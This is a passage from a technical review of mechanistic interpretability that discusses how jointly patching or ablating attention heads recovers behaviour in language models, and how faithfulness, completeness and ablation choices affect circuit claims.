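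Another test separated where the 30 heads attend from what they read there. Restoring only their attention patterns recovered 0.47 of the retrieval gap, and restoring only their values recovered 0.24. Restoring their full outputs recovered 0.71, the sum of the two, though the interval for the values-only result runs from −0.01 to 0.42. For induction, restoring the two parts separately recovered 0.27 and 0.44, which sum to 0.71, but restoring the full outputs recovered only 0.56. The retrieval result suggests that a set of heads can have a strong collective effect even when the separate effects of its attention patterns and values add up to the effect of its full outputs.

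#### Noise, random heads and small gaps

As a control, the study replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same size and restored the same number of top heads. Restoring them recovered 0.96 of the retrieval gap in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.55 in Qwen3-1.7B, similar to or higher than the recovery under rounding. In Qwen3-4B, recovery under noise was −0.08, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.20. The heads in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B may therefore be vulnerable to any disturbance of this size, not just to rounding.

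In a separate experiment, the study compared protecting the top ten heads with protecting random heads. Keeping the top ten at eight-bit precision while the rest of the model used four bits recovered 23% to 34% of the lost retrieval accuracy. Protecting random heads recovered nothing in the two Qwen models, but in Llama-3.2-3B it recovered about half as much as protecting the selected heads. The choice of heads therefore matters less in Llama-3.2-3B than the model's high joint recovery might suggest.

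Some of the study's recovery values are very large because the gap to be recovered was small. Before rounding activations, the study mixes each activation's values together to spread out extreme ones. A less thorough version of this mixing left a retrieval gap of only 0.15 nats in Qwen3-4B, and restoring the top 100 heads gave a recovery of 3.63, with an interval from 2.24 to 10.64.

#### Patching written-out reasoning

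*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* also reports that single heads have little effect. The study tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 arithmetic word problems. An example in the prompt leads the model to write out its reasoning in the clean run and to give only an answer in the corrupted run. The study took each head's output at every token of the written reasoning and inserted it just after "The answer is" in the corrupted run.

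It grouped the tokens by part of speech, such as nouns, numbers and verbs, and chose the three best heads for each group. The joint patch combined these heads, usually about a dozen, and each head supplied its activation from the group where it had performed best.

Patching one head at a time produced no meaningful shift towards the clean run. Patching the heads together brought the next-token predictions closer to those of the clean run. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, fell from 0.3865 to 0.2415, or about 38%. Results varied widely between problems, with a remaining divergence of 0.002 on one and 0.630 on another, close to the maximum possible value of 0.693.

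Inserting activations from a different problem also moved the predictions towards the clean run, but by less, so some of the effect did not depend on the numbers or names in the original problem. Random activations had almost no effect on the margin between the right answer and its strongest competitor.

The random control is useful but does not remove selection bias. For each problem, the study searched for the best heads and then measured their joint effect on that same problem. The search with real activations could choose among several parts of speech for each head, while the control had only one random vector per head, so the real search had more chances to find a combination that worked by luck. The selected heads also varied between problems, with about 90 to 100 different heads appearing across the 32 problems. The results support the claim that activations from written-out reasoning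 can influence the answer, but they do not identify one fixed set of heads that does this.

### Removing the same heads

Most of these studies also disabled some of the heads they had found, with mixed results. *In-Context Fixation* zeroed heads that it had identified by their direct contributions to the "cat" and "dog" logits. The model still gave "dog" almost no probability on the all-cat prompts, and its accuracy on balanced prompts fell. The discussion section describes the zeroed heads as the four that recovered 87.6%, but the results section gives a different selection, with L10H5 and L11H2 as the top two. Only L10H5 is among the four, so the experiment does not show what removing the four patched heads would do.

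*Many Biases, One Circuit* tested whether ablating single heads would make models less likely to follow a cue. In four of five models, ablating the best of 40 to 50 heads reduced cue-following by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head. The exception was L18H19 in OLMo-2-7B, the head that could reverse over half of the flips. Ablating it lowered cue-following from 58% to 48%, but also lowered accuracy without a cue from 100% to 83%. These single-head tests do not measure the effect of ablating all eight together.

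In the fruit experiment, zeroing every head in layer 12 left 92.6% of the clean logit difference. On the corrupted prompt, the same ablation moved the logit difference from −10.72 to 0.08. That would count as 54% recovery under the formula, even though zeros carry no information about "Mango". Part of the pair's 74.8% recovery may therefore come from removing evidence for "Orange", but not all of it can, because the joint patch made the model prefer "Mango" by about 4.3 logits.

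Only the chain-of-thought study found that ablation eliminated the behaviour. With written-out reasoning, the model solved 21 of the 32 problems, but it solved none when the heads selected by Jensen–Shannon divergence were zeroed.

| Heads zeroed | With reasoning | Answer only | Equation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Selected with real activations | 0 | 4 | 3 |
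| Selected with random activations | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Random heads | 12 | 5 | 11 |

Patching random heads caused much less damage in the reasoning condition, so the selected heads do influence the model's output. But heads selected for their response to random activations were almost as damaging. A search for heads with large effects may therefore find heads that are easy to disrupt, regardless of what information they carry. The damage to plain equations also suggests that many of the selected heads support arithmetic in general, not just written-out reasoning.

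### Recurring patterns

Patching several heads together usually recovers much more than patching one. This is the least surprising finding, since additive effects would produce it. It may also reflect which experiments researchers choose to run, because they have more reason to try a joint patch when single heads do little.

There is weaker evidence that heads patched together recover more than the sum of their separate effects. The surplus in *In-Context Fixation* could come from measuring probability, and the surplus in the fruit experiment comes from a single pair of prompts. The retrieval results use log probability, which is closer to an additive scale but still flattens out as the right token becomes almost certain. Their single-head effects are also too uncertain to rule out a simple sum. Counts of flipped answers can't show whether the combined effect exceeds the sum either.

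Selection is a bigger concern for chain-of-thought reasoning, where the search and the test used the same problem, than for the retrieval and cue-following studies, which scored their sets of heads mostly or entirely on new prompts. For the heads in Pythia-1B, held-out prompts would address the concern about selection, and a recovery curve in logits would address the concern about the score.

| Study | Model and task | Score and sample | Best head alone | Heads together | Controls |
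|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Nanda | GPT-2 XL, factual recall; MLPs instead of heads | Probability; 145 prompt pairs | Weak peak for single layers | 1.40 to 1.75 times the summed peak | Other scores and corruption methods |
| *In-Context Fixation* | Pythia-1B, labelling animals | Probability; 400 cases in the layer test | 16.7% | 2 heads: 39.1%; 4 heads: 87.6%; 8 heads: 129.8% | Other sets of layers; none for sets of heads |
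| *Many Biases, One Circuit* | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, misleading cues | Answers flipped back; 151 to 156 flips per model | 53% to 63% in another model, OLMo-2-7B | 8 heads: 69% to 92% | Random sets: at most 8%; left-out cue types: 60% to 98% |
| *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* | Qwen3-4B, retrieval after rounding | Log probability; 500 test prompts | None of 12 clearly helps | 30 heads: 71% | Noise of the same size: −8%; random heads at eight bits: no benefit |
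| *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* | Qwen3-4B, induction after rounding | Log probability; 500 test prompts | 7 of 12 help | 30 heads: 56% | Noise of the same size: 44% |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* | Qwen2.5-0.5B, arithmetic word problems | Jensen–Shannon divergence; 32 problems | No meaningful shift | About a dozen heads: 38% of the distance removed | Random activations: margin recovery near zero |
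| Informal fruit experiment | Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, naming the missing fruit | Logit difference; one prompt pair | 17.2% | 2 heads: 74.8% | Zeroing the whole layer; no random heads |

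## Does a high joint recovery show that the circuit has been found?

Patching only part of a circuit can give a joint recovery of 1, even when recovery is measured in logits on new prompts. In Munigety's sweep, patching L9H9 alone restored the clean score, although L9H9 relies on the S-inhibition heads to direct it to the right name. When researchers call a set of heads "the circuit", they usually mean more than that the heads' clean outputs restore the behaviour, and they need other experiments to support those further claims.

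| Claim | Experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: the heads can restore the behaviour from this corrupted prompt | Patch their clean outputs into the corrupted run | The score rises to its clean value |
| Necessity: the model needs the heads | Corrupt or ablate them in the clean run | The score falls |
| Faithfulness: the heads reproduce the behaviour without the others | Ablate every other head in the clean run | The score barely changes |
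| Completeness and minimality: no head is missing or superfluous | Remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then remove the circuit's heads one by one | The circuit and the model keep similar scores, and every head matters in some condition |

Joint recovery comes from the first experiment, denoising, which can't test necessity because it never removes the heads from a working model. It doesn't test faithfulness either, partly because the stored clean outputs reflect the effects of earlier heads, including heads outside the set. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) add in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that information from the patched heads can flow through components outside the circuit. In a faithfulness test, the circuit's heads must compute their own outputs, and the ablated heads around them can't pass on information specific to the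 clean prompt.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "sufficiency" for a circuit's accuracy when everything outside it is ablated, which is closer to what the table calls faithfulness. That paper and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) use "completeness" for the effect of ablating the circuit itself, which is a test of necessity.

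### Testing the IOI circuit

The definitions of completeness and minimality in the table come from Wang and colleagues. Write `F(C)` for the mean logit difference when every head outside the circuit `C` is mean-ablated, and `M` for the whole model. `K` is a set of heads to remove, and `v` is a single head:

```
faithfulness:   |F(M) − F(C)|
                should be small

completeness:   |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|
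                should be small for every subset K of C

minimality:     |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|
                should be large for at least one K, for each head v in C
```

The IOI circuit did well on faithfulness, keeping 87% of the model's performance (its logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56). But Wang and colleagues left every MLP running, so the circuit's attention heads did not achieve this alone. When the researchers removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer perform the task.

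A faithful circuit can be incomplete. For example, a model might contain two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. The completeness test removes that circuit from both the proposed circuit and the full model. The proposed circuit is then empty and fails, while the model still produces the answer using the second circuit.

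The real circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search for the largest difference between circuit and model. The differences were small for the random subsets and whole classes, but the greedy search found differences of up to 3.09 logits, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. The circuit failed this hardest test of completeness, and the subsets the search found mixed heads from several classes in ways that Wang and colleagues could not interpret.

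In the minimality test, every head had some set `K` of other heads such that, with `K` already removed, removing the head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. The choice of `K` matters because, in the model with two identical circuits, removing one head has no effect until the other circuit is gone. A threshold of 1% is low, though, so a head can pass it without contributing much.

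Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large discrepancies for both circuits. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the smaller circuit, even though it was known to be missing heads.

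### Can a circuit have a share of the behaviour?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted the IOI circuit and the heads outside it, separately and together, and measured the effects. They used 1,000 prompt pairs, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompts, and patched each head at every position.

| Heads corrupted in the clean run | Fall in logit difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 ± 0.14 |
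| The other 118 heads | 1.44 ± 0.08 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 ± 0.15 |

If the two groups acted independently, corrupting all the heads would lower the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual fall is 2.52 smaller, after allowing for rounding. This difference is the cross-interaction between the two groups:

```
3.68 = 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52        (rounded)
```

It arises because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on the circuit. Corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so their clean outputs favour the correct name. If the circuit is already corrupted, corrupting them raises the logit difference by 1.08, which means their clean outputs favoured the wrong name. Corrupting all the heads lowered the logit difference less than corrupting the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the pattern is not an artefact of averaging.

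A circuit's "share" of the behaviour is therefore ambiguous. If the circuit is corrupted first, it accounts for 4.75/3.68, or 129%, of the heads' total effect. If the other heads are corrupted first, the circuit accounts for the remaining 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24, or 61%. Both figures are correct, but they describe the circuit under different conditions. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, gives 95%. This average divides the total between the two groups but doesn't predict the result of either experiment.

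Under the ratio definitions in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the same figures give the circuit a faithfulness of 0.61, where a perfect circuit would score 1, and a completeness of −0.29, where it would score 0. Joint denoising would produce a different number, because the heads outside the circuit would respond to the patch instead of keeping their corrupted outputs. A claim like "the circuit explains 61% of the behaviour" is meaningful only with a description of what the other heads were doing.

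### What did the donor prompt supply?

A high recovery also does not show what information the patched activations carried. They may contain the rule the model needs to follow, or just the answer. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing the donor prompt, which supplies the activations.

Wessel did this with prompts that demonstrate a rule through examples. Each example is a sequence of three arbitrary tokens, in which the third repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). The prompt ends with two new tokens, and the model has to supply the third. The proposed circuit has three stages. Abstraction heads represent the tokens by their roles, induction heads predict the next role from the pattern, and retrieval heads find the token that fills it.

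In the main experiment, the donor had ten examples and the target prompt had only one. The matched donor shared its last example with the target. One control used a donor with the same rule but entirely different tokens. The other patched the same number of random heads from outside the circuit, at the same positions. These are the percentages of correct answers over 200 prompts per row:

| Model and rule | No patch | All three stages | Induction heads, matched donor | Induction heads, different tokens | Random heads |
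|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, ABA | 16.5 | 87.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2-2B, ABB | 57.0 | 93.0 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABA | 59.5 | 94.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABB | 66.5 | 97.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABA | 27.0 | 95.5 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABB | 55.0 | 97.0 | 86.0 | 68.5 | 59.5 |

The results with random heads make it unlikely that patching just any set of this many heads would improve the answers as much. Patching random heads lowered Gemma's accuracy and raised that of the other two models by three to seven percentage points, much less than patching the circuit's heads did. Wessel matched the random heads to the circuit's by number but not by layer, so the circuit's advantage could still come from the depth of its heads.

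The donor with different tokens tests whether the induction heads just copy the answer. Its answer does not appear in the target prompt, so any improvement must come from information that applies to both sets of tokens. In Llama, the improvement from the induction heads was about the same with either donor. In Gemma and Qwen, the donor with different tokens produced 69% and 52% of the matched donor's improvement on the ABA rule. The rest may depend on the particular tokens.

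Wessel ran this control only for the induction heads, so it doesn't show how much of the recovery from all three stages depends on copying. Patching the retrieval heads alone raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA to 67%, perhaps because those heads carried the answer. The full patch raised accuracy to 87.5%, and Wessel argues that simple copying would have raised it to 99%, the model's accuracy with ten examples. This argument is weak because imperfect copying could also give less than 99%.

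A second experiment gives better evidence that the donor supplies the rule. The target prompt contained only the two new tokens, with no examples. Gemma tended to answer with the first token when Wessel patched induction and retrieval heads from an ABA donor, and with the second when the donor followed ABB. Accuracy rose from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 7.5% to 72.5% for ABB, while patching random heads gave 0.5% and 8.5%. The target prompt was the same in both cases, so only the patched activations could have determined which token Gemma chose.

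#### When the control donor works just as well

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* reports a case where a donor control reverses the interpretation of a high recovery. Ablating five selected heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct damaged its performance at adding and subtracting times. Restoring the leading head's clean activations at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head. On its own, this recovery could suggest that the head conveys which operation to perform.

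To test this, the paper copied the head's activations from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. This raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But copying activations from a control prompt that also used subtraction raised it by 1.338. The head therefore carried general information about the prompt, and the experiment gave no evidence that it carried an instruction to add.

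The paper found no clean transfer of an operation in any attention head it tested this way, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its positive controls recovered known signals only in other settings, so the same signals might still exist in these models in a form the test can't detect.

### Scoring circuits of many sizes

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced, scores methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness on a clean prompt, usually with activations from a counterfactual prompt in place of those outside the circuit:

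```
f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

m(C) = logit difference with everything outside C ablated
m(M) = logit difference of the whole model
m(∅) = logit difference with every component ablated
```

This looks like normalized recovery, but the benchmark ablates everything outside the circuit, while joint recovery restores the circuit and lets the other components respond. The benchmark's circuits consist of connections between components, and including a whole head counts as including all of its outgoing connections.

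Each method produces ten circuits, containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. The benchmark plots faithfulness against this fraction and computes two areas:

```
circuit performance ratio (CPR)  = area under f             higher is better
circuit-model distance (CMD)     = area between f and 1     0 is best
```

A circuit scores well on CPR if it performs the task well, even if it does so by leaving out harmful components. CMD measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the model's, so overshooting worsens the score. For example, suppose that faithfulness is 1.2 over half of the range of sizes and 0.8 over the other half. CPR is then 1, the same as for a circuit that matches the model at every size, because the errors cancel. CMD is 0.2 because it averages the sizes of the errors, ignoring their signs. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had used "faithfulness" for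 both task performance and similarity to the model, and that each needs its own measure.

A single recovery value describes one set of heads, while these areas describe how well a method works across circuit sizes. A researcher therefore cannot make a method look better by reporting only its most favourable circuit. However, the areas depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with at most 10% of the connections make up only a tenth of the range, and those with more than half make up 50% of it. A method that recovered nothing until it included every connection would have a CMD of about 0.75, the same as random circuits scored on IOI in GPT-2 small. A researcher who wants a short list of heads should also look at the left end of the curve.

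The benchmark also gives evidence that individual effects can be poor predictors of joint effects. Ranking connections by exact patching gave the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.02. On the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, it scored 0.49, while the best gradient-based estimate scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because they could run it on only a smaller number of examples. They add that it measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

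### How the ablation method changes the score

Every faithfulness test must replace the components outside the circuit with something. In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the procedure for the IOI circuit, which originally scored 87%.

Replacing activations outside the circuit with values from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every position instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially. Some combinations of these choices scored above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which specifies both connections and positions, had a median well over 100%.

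Faithfulness was also higher when the subject came first in the opening clause than when the indirect object did, and it increased with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages. Scores were much higher when calculated as the mean of the per-prompt percentages rather than as the ratio of the means. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit may therefore match the model on average because large errors in opposite directions cancel.

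Miller and colleagues do not conclude that one procedure is right. In their example, a small compiled model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. The circuit appears not to need this connection when its activation is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes, but appears to need it when the activation is set to zero, because that destroys the position information. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position is part of the task.

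#### Later evidence

The knockout by Vaidvanathan and colleagues fits this pattern. Ablating the heads outside the IOI circuit caused a loss of 1.44 logits in their experiment, compared with 0.46 in Wang and colleagues' original test. The later study used activations from corrupted prompts instead of averages, although it also left the circuit's heads intact at every position.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared zero and mean ablation when evaluating heads for low-resource languages, and found that faithfulness varied more with zero ablation. In Llama-3B, a comparison set the paper labels "near-zero" had the highest faithfulness for several languages, but removing it did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that other heads could perform the same function, or that ablating the remaining heads had removed interference. Either way, a set can reproduce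 the behaviour without being the part the model normally depends on.

Some conclusions depend less on the ablation method. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads using zeros, means, resampled activations and random values with matching statistics. Their method's ROC-AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974, while that of ordinary single-head ablation ranged from 0.603 to 0.753. Repeating a paper's main test with a second ablation method would show how much its result depends on that choice.

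*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that mean ablation gave much more complete circuits than activation patching. Its circuits still did not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that also replaces activations inside the circuit with those from inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

#### Optimal ablation

One response is to choose the replacement that does the least damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablation harms a model. The first, deletion, removes information that the model needs, and only this harm measures the component's importance. The second, spoofing, inserts information that misleads the model, for example by making one part of it respond as if the prompt contained different names.

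Their method replaces a component's activation with a constant, `a*`, chosen to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

```
a* = the value of a that minimises the average of
     loss(model with the component set to a, original model)
```

Replacing a component's output with a constant removes all of its information about the individual prompt. Li and Janson prove that no other replacement that is independent of the prompt can produce a lower average loss than the optimal constant, so any extra damage from zeros, means or randomly drawn activations must come from spoofing. For the median component on the IOI task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation.

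The choice of ablation method also changes how convincing a circuit looks. With 1,000 connections, the best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best circuit under counterfactual ablation, which replaces activations with those from a matched corrupted prompt. Its loss was 62% lower than that of the best circuit under mean ablation, and 88% lower than that of the best circuit when the replacement activations came from random prompts.

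Li and Janson cite the hand-built IOI circuit as evidence for optimal ablation. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the hand-built circuit, so the hand-built circuit was close to optimal. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had about 85% less loss than the hand-built one. This is good evidence for optimal ablation only if the hand-built circuit contains the right components, and its completeness results leave some doubt about that.

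The fitted constants may also give later components useful information, such as that the next word should be a name. That is reasonable if the circuit only has to explain which name the model chooses, but not if it also has to explain why the model produces a name. Mueller and colleagues found that optimal ablation had no general advantage for finding circuits. As they expected, circuits found with counterfactual activations did better when they were also scored with counterfactual activations.

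### The case for a narrower claim

Sufficiency is still a real finding despite these problems. In a denoising experiment, the experimenter changes chosen activations and leaves the corrupted prompt alone, so a change in the output is an effect of changing those activations. This holds even if the heads aren't necessary or another set would work as well.

Heimersheim and Nanda defend patching because it can isolate one difference between prompts. The result omits components that handle what the two prompts share, but this isn't a failure of the method, because the experiment held that information constant.

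They recommend narrow contrasts for exploring a model and a wider range of prompts for confirming a circuit. The confirming experiment should vary everything the circuit supposedly processes while corrupting all the components outside it. They also note that circuit studies typically don't claim to have found the smallest possible set of components.

A defensible claim from joint denoising might read, "On IOI prompts from these templates, with the second name swapped, restoring these eight heads at END recovers 0.9 of the logit difference in GPT-2 small." This claim includes the contrast, positions, score and model. It does not imply that the eight heads would recover as much if the names were changed, or that the model can produce the answer only through them.

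*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) illustrates why a claim to have found a circuit should specify the prompts used. An IOI circuit found in GPT-2 on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on sentences with added filler text scored 0.33 on the original two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on those sentences. All these scores are far from 1, so the circuits are weak, but the comparison shows how much a change in wording can alter the score.

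A limited explanation can still predict behaviour outside the original experiment. Wang and colleagues reasoned that GPT-2 small detects the subject by its repetition, so repeating the indirect object should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about Mary between the two clauses of a John and Mary prompt, so that both names appeared twice. The model wrongly predicted the subject over the indirect object 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.
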